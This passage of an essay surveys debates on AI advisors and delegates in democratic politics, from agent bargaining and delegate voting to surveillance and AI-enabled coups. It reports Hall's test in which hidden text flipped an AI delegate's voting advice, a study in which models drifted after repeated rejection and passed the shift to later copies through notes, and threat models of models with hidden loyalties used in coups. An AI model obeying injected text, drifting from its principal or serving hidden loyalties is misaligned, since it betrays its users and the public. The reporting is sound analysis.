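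The third difficulty is that the two sides may disagree about who holds the right. If the bar wants a $500 concert every Friday, a right to quiet is worth at least $360 a week to the neighbours, or nearly $19,000 a year, but they get nothing if the bar has a right to make noise. Both sides would send their delegates to the council to fight over the rule. Krier says agents can't eliminate this choice. He would start from the rights that courts have already recognised and leave changes to democratic politics. His proposal would therefore take many small decisions away from government but make the remaining ones more valuable to win.

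### What happened when people tried it

In June 2026 the organisers of a month-long temporary village in Northern California offered participants personal AI agents, and 239 agents were set up. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the agents held 11,593 negotiations about whom to introduce to whom. Among introductions that people accepted, the typical negotiation lasted 4.9 seconds, while getting a yes from both people took a median of 20 hours. Bargaining between agents took almost no time, but people still had to decide, and some had too many promising meetings to arrange. The participants had chosen to spend weeks at an event about technology, so people in an ordinary neighbourhood might be slower.

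Residents also created AI personas that divided $10,000 of community money among competing proposals. One owner said theirs voted "pretty much how I would have", and another had to correct a vote. Nobody asked the owners to confirm the final allocation, though the organisers say this would be necessary if more were at stake.

Hall has tested delegates more directly, mostly on company votes, where real delegation has already begun. JPMorgan has stopped using outside firms for advice on American shareholder votes and built its own AI system (ESG Today, *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*). In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall gave a model the principles of ISS, one of the two dominant advisory firms, and compared its recommendations with the firm's on 35 real proposals. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS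 on more than 90% of them. The test was small, and Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, found 75% agreement when they gave their own model the firm's guidelines.

Then Hall tried to mislead the delegates. The one he had built for himself knew his views on corporate governance and correctly advised him to vote against a proposal about human rights at Microsoft. After he hid a message in the text, invisible to human readers, claiming that large investors supported the proposal, it told him to vote in favour. The ISS version was harder to mislead, but it switched from against to for on a Disney proposal about diversity reporting when he added a section saying that major asset managers backed such ideas. The added section did not change the report Disney would have had to produce. Hall found the weakness in about ten minutes, and he expects campaigns to start testing the wording of ballot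 measures on the leading models. He recommends treating AI as one advisor among several and not letting it vote alone.

A delegate might also misread the person it represents. *Training AI To Govern For Us*, by Hall and two colleagues in Poets&Quants for Execs, describes a Stanford class in which 30 students trained agents to vote for them. On ten proposals that the students had already voted on, the agents matched their votes 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents matched all ten. One's owner had asked it for the hardest questions it could think of, and the other's had told it to argue with him. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching on each proposal, a class of 30 would produce two or more perfect scores only about 3% of the time, so the method of training may have mattered. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now well behind the best,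 and better models would probably guess better. But the students often didn't know what they thought, and better models wouldn't solve that. On those questions a delegate has to interpret its owner's values, and the owner has little to check the interpretation against.

A delegate that starts out faithful may not stay faithful. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* covers 3,680 sessions in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google summarised a technical document. In half of the sessions, a simulated manager rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. The models in those sessions afterwards expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the social system, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Unequal pay and rude managers made no large difference. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that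 read notes written after the repetitive work showed a similar shift, even though their own work was easy.

The shift is small, and Hall and his colleagues warn that some models could tell they were in a study. They also did not test whether the models' actions changed along with their answers. But delegates would often do this kind of work. A delegate that spends months resubmitting a tenant's rebate form to an office that keeps rejecting it would be in much the same position as the models in the experiment, and it would use its notes to remember the tenant.

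Groups of agents have done worse than single ones. In another of Hall's experiments, agents with different goals had to share a budget too small for all of them and could write their own constitution. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents spent almost all their debating time on procedure and raised concerns that they had created loopholes they could no longer track. When the students' agents later met in a simulated legislature where they could buy votes, many bribed agents that were already on their side. One agent sold its vote on the issue its owner cared about least and used the proceeds on the others, though Hall's team thinks that may have been luck. The students had built almost none of the agents with information about how much their owners cared about each issue, or what they would give up to win on another. Krier's bargaining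 requires this information, such as that a quiet night is worth $120 to the family and not $10.

### Who owns the agent

Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told a delegate to file a complaint against the company that runs it. At present the company can change the delegate's behaviour at any time, and the citizen might never find out. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) distinguishes a representative, which acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, which deals with several parties as a matchmaker does. Online platforms usually stand between buyers and sellers and take a cut, often in data or attention. A tenant's delegate that earned money from the landlord's advertising would be a go-between, even if the tenant thought of it as a lawyer.

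Krier relies mainly on competition to keep agents loyal. The law would set the outer limits, companies would offer agents on their own terms within them, and users would leave any company whose agent served them badly. This should work for failures that people notice, such as a missed deadline. It works less well if an agent softens one sentence in a comment about AI regulation, because the user has nothing to compare it with. Users who switch companies also have to move all the information their old agent had. Participants in the village partly solved this by asking the AI they normally used to write down the information it had about them, editing the result and giving it to their new agent.

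Hall wants agents to owe users a duty closer to the one a lawyer owes a client, along with technology that would reveal when an agent had followed the company's instructions instead of the user's. Neither exists yet for political delegates. Krier works for Google DeepMind, though he writes in a personal capacity, and Hall advises Meta. These ties make Hall's demand for limits on the companies more notable, and are a reason to look harder at Krier's confidence in the market.

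### Whether AI should vote at all

Some critics would object even to a perfectly loyal delegate. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, should not be used in formal democratic decisions. They ask what would be lost even if models predicted people's views well, which they may not.

AI delegates would make results harder for the losing side to accept. Anyone can understand a majority vote and check the count. If a model reads everyone's views and writes a compromise, the people disfavoured by it can't inspect how the model reached it, and running the model again might produce a different one. Democracy also gives people practice in governing themselves, which they don't get when a delegate takes part for them. People can change their minds when they meet someone who disagrees, but a delegate trained on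 last year's survey will keep defending the opinions they held then.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that delegates would be as wise collectively as the people they replace, and refer to a theorem of Condorcet's. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all use equally accurate delegates that are built on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Real voters aren't independent either, and delegates that had learned from different people wouldn't be identical, so the true gap would be smaller. But it would grow as more people used the same few models.

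This objection applies much more to some of the delegate's work for the tenant than to the rest. Lazar and Manuali support using models to help citizens find information, get personal advice about public services and follow public debate, once the models are reliable enough. That includes reading agendas, explaining the proposal, claiming the rebate and reporting the councillor's vote, but not casting the tenant's vote in a referendum. The comment is somewhere in between, and it matters whether the tenant thought about it or just pressed a button.

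Low and Duys, who built a system of the kind that Lazar and Manuali criticise, give the best reply in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They argue that such systems should be compared with what happens now, when most people are absent from the meetings that affect them. A tenant committee may decide on a rent increase with five people in the room. On Low and Duys's platform, Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, joins discussions on the user's behalf, and proposes and ranks statements that the group might agree on. Users can later correct what their agent said, and the platform then recalculates the result. This partly answers the complaint about frozen opinions, but not the one about losers, because a tenant on the losing side would still have to trust the agents' rankings. The committee could get around that by putting the agreed statement to an ordinary vote of the tenants.

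Low and Duys acknowledge the platform's shortcomings. An agent that asks parents how worried they are about children's mental health online will find more support for banning social media for under-15s than one that asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do. The winning statements tend to be bland. The hardest part has been getting people to come back and correct their agents, even with emails that point out the position they are most likely to disagree with. Low and Duys warn that if people never correct their agent, it ends up representing the company that built the model. Many of the people drawn to delegates because they don't have time to follow the council won't have time to check on a delegate either.

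## The case that political decisions would change little

Sceptics can accept that advisors would make people better informed and that delegates would save them time, yet still expect governments to decide much as they do now. Their reasons are that people in politics want different things, public agencies have to serve conflicting aims, and many voters are attached to their mistakes. Most of the writers who make these arguments were considering something narrower than a superhuman advisor for everyone, and several expect AI to change government in other ways. Their arguments therefore need extra premises to support the sceptical conclusion.

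### Interests that outlast the facts

In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han write that they think assemblies of citizens chosen by lot can be useful but leave out most of politics. They were responding to an idea popular among AI researchers, which is to have such assemblies reason together about a problem, perhaps with AI helping them find common ground.

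The sceptical argument starts from the premise that people enter politics as members of groups, such as churches, unions and parties, and work out what they want inside those groups. The groups compete for power because their interests conflict. Democracy lasts only while the losers expect to win something later, since otherwise they have no reason to accept defeat. The groups therefore need compromises that the losers can live with, which they reach by dealing with each other repeatedly. The conclusion that political decisions would change little also depends on the premise that better facts would leave all of this largely unchanged.

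Farrell and Han's main example comes from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, about the algorithm that ranks American patients for donated kidneys. The weight it gave to a patient's age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families, who had other ideas of what was fair. Reaching a compromise took a decade, far longer than anyone had expected. Some people were still unhappy with it, but most could accept it. Farrell and Han use the philosopher John Dewey's term for a group like this, a *public*. Its members share a problem, recognise that they do, and act on it together. Farrell and Han think this public succeeded because it lasted long enough for its members to develop some common purpose.

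Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Islamic centres, churches, Black barbershops, rural groups and 500 child-care centres. In 2022, while the coalition was preparing to campaign for a large package of social laws, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. The coalition's progressive Christians were furious, but its Muslim members, the barbershops and some rural members supported the decision. The coalition held together, and the laws passed in 2023 with a one-vote majority in the state senate. Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings, including a four-hour organisers' meeting every other Monday. An advisor could have estimated how much a split would hurt the child-care bill, but the members would still have had to decide whether the bill was worth working alongside people they disagreed with about abortion.

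The added premise about facts is the weakest part of the argument, and Farrell and Han's own account gives a reason to doubt it. If people work out their interests inside groups, the group's beliefs about the world help determine those interests. A union that supports a tariff may stop supporting it after learning that it will eliminate more of its members' jobs than it saves. The union and the employers would still be opponents, but they might agree about the tariff.

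### Aims with no common measure

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a different argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to a picture of government in which leaders set the goals and AI carries them out exactly, and their objection would apply even if everyone in a country belonged to the same party. The works they criticize include Hall's essay on political superintelligence and a 2025 paper by Krier and two co-authors, which suggests that a single vast AGI system might do the work of a bureaucracy.

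Farrell and Shalizi take their first premise from Herbert Simon, who helped found both AI research and the modern study of organisations. It is that public agencies usually have several aims that can't be measured on a single scale. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration was supposed to help the unemployed immediately and also to revive the economy, and the best projects for one aim weren't always the best for the other. Their second premise is that "you can't optimize a trade-off", as the computer scientist Ben Recht puts it. A system can optimise only once someone has said how much of one aim is worth giving up for another.

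Suppose a public works agency has three plans that cost the same. Plan A employs 30,000 people this winter and adds $50 million to next year's output. Plan B employs 20,000 and adds $150 million, and plan C employs 18,000 and adds $120 million. An advisor can reject plan C because plan B is better on both counts. Plan A provides 10,000 more jobs than plan B but $100 million less output, so the advisor can also calculate that A is better only if a winter's job is worth more than $10,000 of later output. But it can't calculate whether a job is worth that much to someone who has been out of work for two years.

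The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom to explain why it rarely works for an agency to set such a figure in advance. Lindblom thought that people can't say in general how they rank freedom against security, or low taxes against better schools. They find out by choosing between particular policies, and their ranking changes with how much of one value they would have to give up. An official might value a job at $10,000 when 10,000 jobs are at stake, but at a different figure when a million are.

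The last premise is that these choices come up at every level of an organisation. Many courts use software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Narayanan reports that when judges override the score, it is often because the defendant is young and so less to blame, which the designers hadn't taken into account. Even if a president gave an AI system perfect instructions, thousands of such choices would still have to be made within the week.

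The claim that these aims have no common measure is too strong, and Narayanan's paper also contains the best evidence against it. Courts that jail people before trial take away some people's freedom to protect other people's safety. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson compared the two by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, so detention is justified only for people who are extremely likely to commit a serious crime. No existing scoring tool can identify such people. Others can dispute the method, but it allowed evidence to inform a choice between conflicting principles.

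In another study that Narayanan cites, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if courts followed an algorithm's predictions about which defendants would commit crimes. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The judges' existing decisions were like plan C. Someone who cared mostly about safety and someone who cared mostly about liberty could both have had more of what they wanted, so the study didn't need a common measure.

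So Farrell and Shalizi are right that no advisor can choose between A and B for a government, but ruling out plan C could be a very large improvement. They expect some gains themselves. AI is good at translating between the jargons of different armed services, for example, and that problem is serious enough that the US Department of Defense has a programme for it. They also expect AI to handle rare and unfamiliar cases badly, and officials to game the reports it writes. Better models might fix the trouble with rare cases, but even with a perfect forecaster, someone would still have to decide how much a job is worth.

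### Errors that cost the voter nothing

A near-free advisor could reduce rational ignorance by informing, in seconds, people who had stayed uninformed to save time. But the economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* that ignorance isn't the main problem with voters.

Suppose 10% of voters are well informed and the other 90% toss a coin. In a large electorate, the coin-tossers give each of two candidates about 45% of the total vote, so their mistakes cancel out and whoever wins most of the informed voters wins the election. But a fairly small shared error can change the result. If 56% of the uninformed voters prefer the worse candidate, that candidate gets 0.9 × 56% = 50.4% of the vote and wins, even if every informed voter chooses the other one.

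Caplan's evidence that voters share errors comes from a 1996 survey in which 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans answered the same questions. The two groups clearly differed on 34 of the 37 questions. For instance, 89% of the economists but only 26% of the public attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand. The public was also much more pessimistic about foreign trade and more worried about technology destroying jobs. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan concludes that such mistakes compound each other.

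His explanation is *rational irrationality*, which means that people indulge beliefs they enjoy when being wrong does them little harm. A surgeon might like to believe that he operates just as well drunk, but acting on that belief would ruin him. The same surgeon can vote on an equally foolish belief about economics and lose nothing, because his vote almost certainly won't change the result.

In Caplan's example, limits on foreign trade leave every voter $1,000 worse off, but believing in those limits gives each voter $10 worth of satisfaction. The belief is worth keeping as long as the chance that one vote decides the election is below 1%, because the expected loss from voting on it is then less than $10. If the chance is one in ten million, the belief costs its holder an expected hundredth of a cent. So everyone votes for the limits and ends up $990 worse off.

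Near-free advice would probably help people who are rationally ignorant, because it would cut the time needed to find the answer. That time was never the obstacle for people who are rationally irrational. They like what they believe, and their mistakes would still do them almost no harm.

Caplan's survey shows that people share mistakes, but it doesn't show that they hold them because doing so feels good. In *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Jeffrey Friedman offers ignorance as a rival explanation. He recalls a conference at which economists wondered why rich countries kept giving foreign aid after the economist Peter Bauer had argued that it did harm. They suggested various unsavoury motives, including that giving aid makes people feel good. A simpler explanation is that most people who support aid have never heard of Bauer. Ignorance can also lead people to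 make the same mistake. If the news reports every factory that closes but few of the small firms that hire, people who know only what the news reports will all think jobs are vanishing.

Other critics doubted that the gap between economists and the public was as large as Caplan thought. Caplan replied that it was much larger than the gap between the American public's far left and far right. He had also found that economists' incomes and political views didn't explain it. Still, the best-educated non-economists were closer to the economists, and their gap was 77% of the average. That suggests knowledge makes some difference, though educated people also differ from others in many other ways.

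Vaccine refusal fits Caplan's theory badly. If Shulman is right that it killed a disproportionate number of conservatives, some people held on to a political belief that put their lives at risk. The risk was small for a healthy young person but not for a 75-year-old, whom Caplan would expect to think as carefully as the surgeon does. Ignorance, or distrust of the people giving the advice, explains this better than the idea that people reason carelessly when their mistakes have little effect on them.

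Shulman partly accepts Caplan's view of voters. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that people who follow politics closely often do it for the pleasure of having their views confirmed. He can imagine them buying an AI that reasons well about whether code will run or a tap will work, but reasons differently about their religion or party. He adds that hardly anyone wants a service that openly lies to them, and that even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, or "truth". If people could easily tell honest AI from dishonest AI, keeping a comfortable false belief would take more effort. In Caplan's example, the belief might then be worth $2 to each voter instead of $10, still far more than it costs.

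### How quickly organisations can change

Even when officials have the right answer and want to use it, their organisations take time to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argued that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

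Narayanan argues that officials work out their goals while making policy and that front-line staff use their own judgement in applying it, which helps explain why political decisions would change little. When Kentucky gave its judges risk scores, for instance, those in mostly white rural counties eased their bail decisions more than those in racially mixed urban ones. Narayanan rejects almost all of the picture many technologists have, in which policymakers state their goals, find the policy that best achieves them, and hand it to staff who apply it faithfully.

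This argument is about when decisions would change, so it supports the sceptics only for a while. Kapoor and colleagues also reject the idea that a bottleneck settles the matter. Their example is medicine, where some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by simulating part of it, and how regulators would have to change. An advisor could help with those questions too, but a regulator would still have to accept a simulation in place of some patients, and would probably want years of evidence that simulations can be trusted.

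### A vaccine and a kidney

If everyone in a dispute believed the same perfect advisor, which told them what each option would do or gave the best possible odds where nobody could be sure, their disagreements about facts would disappear and only those about values or interests would remain.

Suppose a vaccine has done well in early trials, and a regulator must either approve it now or wait three months for more data. The advisor reports that waiting would let the disease kill 30,000 more people, and that there is a 2% chance the vaccine has a fault that would kill 5,000 people but that the extra data would reveal. Approving now would therefore cause 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 expected deaths. Many people think it is worse for a government to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, but to prefer waiting they would have to think it more than 300 times worse. Hardly anyone does, so people with different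 values would agree to approve the vaccine now.

If waiting led to only 300 deaths, it would be the better choice for anyone who thought causing a death was more than three times as bad as failing to prevent one. Plenty of people might think so, and the regulator would again face a dispute about values. How much advice can settle therefore depends on where the facts put the break-even point. The facts are enough to settle the decision if that point falls well outside the range of values that people hold.

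In the kidney case, the break-even point often falls in the middle of that range. Suppose one kidney could go to either of two patients. The younger would gain 20 years of life and has waited one year, while the older would gain 8 years and has waited six. The younger would gain 12 more years and the older has waited 5 years longer, so the break-even point is 12/5 = 2.4 years of life for each year of waiting. Two people who both have the facts right can therefore disagree about who should get the kidney. Someone who thinks a year of waiting should count as much as two years of life would choose the younger patient, while someone who thinks it should count as much as three would choose the older.

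Perfect advice would therefore end most of the disagreement about how fast to approve a vaccine in a severe pandemic. People would still argue about whether researchers may deliberately infect volunteers, and a president's opponents might still prefer the vaccine to arrive after the election. Advice might remove about a quarter of the disagreement over how to allocate donated kidneys, though that is a guess. It would end arguments about how long each patient would live, which transplants would fail, and how a proposed rule would affect older patients or people with a particular disease. That could have shortened the decade of debate by years, but doctors, patients and donor families would still have disagreed about what was fair.

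When vaccines are scarce, someone has to decide who gets them first, as with donated kidneys. Narayanan describes a study which argued that giving scarce COVID-19 vaccines to the people with the most social contacts would save vastly more lives than giving them to the oldest. Even if that is correct, a government might think it has a duty to protect the frail first, or dislike rewarding people for socializing. An advisor told to save as many lives as possible would have settled whether those concerns should count, without anyone noticing the question. Narayanan thinks something like this has already happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have put the benefit from each organ ahead of other considerations, such as who deserves it, with little public debate.

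### What the sceptics' opponents can reply

Many disputes that seem to be about values also contain false claims. In Caplan's survey, most of the public thought foreign aid was a heavy burden on the economy, though it was a tiny part of the federal budget. Someone who says a country should look after its own people first is stating a value, but how strongly they object to aid may depend on what they think it costs. An advisor could give them the right figure, which would change their view if the wrong one was their reason for objecting. But if they believed the wrong figure because they already disliked aid, they would probably find another reason to object.

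Advisors could also find compromises that people have missed. Caplan describes government programmes that take a few cents from each taxpayer and give millions to a small group, which lobbies hard to keep them. Congress couldn't easily close such programmes one at a time. The economist Donald Wittman suggested putting thousands of them into a single bill, so that the total saving would be large enough for voters to notice. Congress did something similar when it closed military bases after the Cold War. An advisor could search for many more packages like this. It could also have told the kidney negotiators overnight what would happen if the healthiest kidneys went to the patients likely to live longest and the rest went to those who had waited longest.

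Farrell and Han allow that AI might help in this way. They think the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements people with different opinions can support, might find common purpose even among groups with opposing interests. But the kidney negotiators may have accepted the final rule partly because they had spent ten years getting used to each other. If so, the same rule would have had less support if an AI had produced it in a week. Nobody knows how much of the decade the negotiators spent on analysis and how much on building trust, so it is unclear how much time AI advice could save.

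Shulman replies that science changed what governments do even though powerful people resisted it. This is true of disease but has been less true of trade. Economists have been trying to talk the public out of protectionism since Frédéric Bastiat in nineteenth-century France, and Caplan's survey shows that they had made little progress by 1996. His own theory suggests this is because people who ignored the germ theory of disease could lose a child, while people who ignore the theory of trade lose almost nothing by their own mistake. Advice should therefore change minds fastest where people can see the results in their own lives.

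Voters' mistakes also limit governments less than Caplan's theory might suggest. He finds it puzzling that policy isn't far worse, given what the public believes. Part of his explanation is that educated people vote more and agree with economists somewhat more often. Leaders also seem to have some room to follow advice that voters wouldn't have chosen.

The premises that interests conflict, that decisions involve trade-offs, and that a single vote hardly ever matters still hold after these replies. The claim that voters mostly choose their errors is much weaker. But even if all of them were true, political decisions would change little only if governments were already doing about as well as their conflicting aims allow, so that any gain for one aim meant a loss for another. The simulation of bail decisions suggests that courts are far from that point. The failed COVID-19 test is another example,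 since hardly anyone, whatever their values, wanted a test that didn't work.

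## The case that cheap advice would upset the balance of power

Fast analysis, complete records and obedient staff would help a government develop a better COVID-19 test, but also identify everyone who went to a protest. Some writers therefore worry more that AI would make the state too strong relative to its citizens, or too weak relative to citizens and companies, than that it would leave government unchanged.

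### A corridor with two exits

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty needs a strong state and a strong society at the same time. Penguin Random House's summary of their 2019 book, *The Narrow Corridor*, describes two ways to lose it. A state that is too weak can't protect people from violent neighbours or oppressive customs, and people can't protect themselves from a state that is too strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call these the absent and the despotic Leviathan, after the sea monster Thomas Hobbes used as an image of the state, and the space between them the narrow corridor.

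A country can stay in the corridor while its state grows, provided that its voters, courts, unions and newspapers grow stronger too. This race is called the *Red Queen effect*, according to the Cato Institute's review of the book, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run just to stay where she is. The race has usually been slow. MIT News reports that Acemoglu and Robinson place parts of Europe at the entrance to the corridor in 511, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman administration with the Franks' political institutions. Magna Carta, which limited the English king's power, came 700 years later.

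Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) point out in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that technology can change the balance much faster. They cite research suggesting that factory work helped bring about democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. They think very capable AI could push countries out of the corridor on either side.

The path to a despotic state begins with *legibility*, the political scientist James Scott's term for how easily a government can see what its people are doing. A state can regulate only what it can measure, which is why it registers births and makes companies report their finances. Much of what governments already have on file is useless to them because nobody can combine it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi give the example of papers in a Nebraska field office that become useful only when combined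 with statistics from Florida and national data from a Washington suburb. An AI system with access to all three could combine them in seconds.

AI also makes it cheaper to watch people. Police usually look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but AI could examine all of it continuously. Bullock and colleagues warn that this could lead to "perfect enforcement". Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of its Full Self-Driving software, which let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. If the fine is $150 and police catch one driver in 1,000, a rolling stop costs 15 cents on average. An AI camera at every junction would raise that to $150, making the law a thousand times harsher without anyone voting for the change.

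Bullock and colleagues say one possible benefit is that lawmakers would have to fix rules that people tolerate only because the police ignore most breaches. But a government might prefer to keep those rules. If everyone breaks some law every week and the state records it, officials can choose to prosecute only their critics and truthfully say that they are all guilty.

The last step happens inside public agencies. When thousands of caseworkers decide who gets a benefit, a minister who wants to punish a town that voted for the opposition needs many of them to cooperate. If one AI system decides every case, the minister only has to change its instructions. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to speed up the move towards such agencies. They argue that very few people will end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately give others a share of control.

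Countries could leave the corridor on the other side if citizens, companies and criminals adopted AI faster than the state. A housing office that received 6,000 appeals a year and spent 50 minutes on each would have 5,000 hours of work, enough for about three caseworkers. If AI delegates made appealing effortless and the number rose to 60,000, the office would need about 30. Meanwhile, companies could use AI to build financial structures that no inspector can follow. Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race" and find both sides of it in the history of digital money. Electronic payments have helped suppress black markets in countries like India, but Bitcoin has made some money laundering easier even though its record of transactions is public. People who see that the state can't enforce its rules or answer their letters have less reason to accept its authority.

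Trying to avoid one exit can lead towards the other. The housing office could cope with 60,000 appeals by letting an AI system decide them, but then whoever instructs the system controls every appeal. A country might have both problems at once if the state can see every tenant's bank balance but can't make sense of a large landlord's accounts. Bullock and colleagues don't estimate how likely either outcome is. That depends partly on whether agencies or private actors gain more capacity.

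Among other remedies, they recommend technology that lets a government learn one fact without seeing everything else. The housing office could confirm that a tenant's income is low enough for a rebate without learning the amount. They would allow exceptions for "authorized privacy piercing" in well-defined circumstances. The technology protects people only as long as someone independent of the government decides when those circumstances apply.

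### What is lost when a leader needs fewer people

In *Where We Are Headed*, Ball (2025) describes how managers can thwart a chief executive's order. Some misinterpret it, while others dislike it and ignore it, carry it out half-heartedly, or follow it so literally that it fails. AI agents would prevent much of this. Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, noted "with interest" that such agents were arriving just as Donald Trump and the Republican Party were promoting the theory of the *unitary executive*, which holds that a president has absolute control over the powers that the Constitution and Congress grant to the office. He wrote that such control might be more possible by the end of Trump's term than anyone had ever imagined.

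Ball wasn't sure that organisations run this way would be better. He expected them to be more top-heavy and more variable, since their results would depend more on the person in charge. That may be tolerable in business, where customers can leave a badly run company, but most people can't easily move away from a badly run country.

In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Gultasli interviews Tom Davidson, who studies these risks at the research organisation Forethought. Like the commenter on Gooen's essay, Davidson thinks that reluctant subordinates restrain leaders. Soldiers are obliged to refuse illegal orders, and officials who receive a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance would probably question it and delay carrying it out, which would give courts or voters a chance to intervene.

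Leaks show most clearly why the number of people matters. If each person working on an illegal surveillance programme has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, a programme that needs 300 people has about a 5% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and 30 people are enough, the chance rises to 74%. Real officials influence each other, so the exact figures mean little. A leader would also find it much easier to pick 30 loyal people than 300. An essay by Truex quotes a similar argument that dictatorships have always needed people to carry out their orders and have been limited by how inhumane those people were willing to be.

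Rulers need workers as well as officials. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that strikes and civil disobedience might no longer constrain a government that could replace the strikers with AI. Workers would then lose much of the power that factory work gave them to press for democracy.

Advice alone doesn't remove these checks. Shulman's advisor could tell a president which official was holding up a vaccine and who should replace them, but the president would still have to find a person willing to take the job. The danger is much greater when AI also does the officials' work.

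Some of what a leader gains would also be good for democracy, because officials obstruct lawful orders as well as illegal ones, and the public elected the president, not them. Liberty depends mainly on officials refusing to break the law, which is a small part of all the delay and resistance in a bureaucracy. Nobody has found a way to get human officials to resist only illegal orders. The designers of AI officials could at least try to make them carry out lawful orders promptly and reject illegal ones.

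### Coups and the rules for AI soldiers

This is roughly what Shulman proposes for armies and police forces. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that democracies avoid coups because rival parties expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. A party that loses an election expects decent treatment and another chance to win. Leaders who want to stay in power after losing must worry that soldiers won't help them. They wouldn't have that worry with AI soldiers unless someone had built in the same reluctance.

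Forethought describes how a country could leave itself open to a coup by its own head of state. During a confrontation with a rival power, the military hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, so developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. A coup might not take many robots, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A company executive might also try to seize power, using either AI abilities that nobody else has or loyalties hidden in the models.

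Shulman's most basic safeguard is that AI forces should reject illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to. They must also resist illegal attempts at reprogramming, because a robot that refuses to fire on a crowd offers little protection if a general can have it reprogrammed overnight.

Sometimes, though, people disagree about what is legal. Shulman mentions constitutional crises in Latin America in which the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court took a side or split, and the army chose the winner. An automated army would have to choose too. He therefore wants rival parties to jointly test how the AI systems would behave in many such crises, and a large supermajority to approve the principles the systems follow. Courts would have to deal with violations very quickly.

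A supermajority rule can make mistakes hard to correct. If changes to the army's principles need two-thirds of the votes, a party with 55% of the seats can't rewrite them on its own, but a party with 34% can stop everyone else from correcting a mistake in them. A system that resists reprogramming could make the mistake even harder to correct. So the proposal works only if researchers first learn to make AI systems reliably do what they are meant to do, as Shulman acknowledges.

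He also suggests holding elections more often when technology is changing very fast. If ten years of change took place in one, a four-year term would contain 40 years' worth, and keeping the amount of change per term the same would require an election about every five months. Wiblin replied that the United States would probably need a constitutional amendment. But Davidson says faster change could also tempt people to give one leader the power to act immediately. If crises unfolded ten times faster, a decision that takes a day would do as much harm as a ten-day delay does now. He would prefer that AI systems negotiate and consult at high speed while elected leaders make the final decision.

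Forethought adds that armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. But a leader can't remove all of them alone, and some leaders might never consider a coup if they didn't see an easy opportunity. The best reason to negotiate the rules early is probably that no country has an army like this yet, so the parties that would have to agree don't know which of them will be in power when it matters.

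### A regime that comes to believe its own propaganda

A ruler with obedient AI could still make terrible decisions based on false beliefs. People may mislead themselves by choosing advisors that flatter them, but Shulman worries more about a government using advisors to mislead a whole country, including its own officials.

In Shulman's example, a ruling party measures its officials' loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. Suppose that 20 of 100 officials believe the party's propaganda and the other 80 pretend to. If the party promotes ten of them and can't tell who is sincere, about two of the ten will be believers. If an AI interviewer catches nine out of ten pretenders, only eight remain alongside the 20 believers, so about seven of the ten will be believers. After the next promotion, with the same test, the share will be about 96%. In Shulman's version, the AI also tries to change the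 officials' opinions, because sincere believers can score higher than pretenders. A party that seeks obedience this way ends up with leaders who can't see what is wrong with the country.

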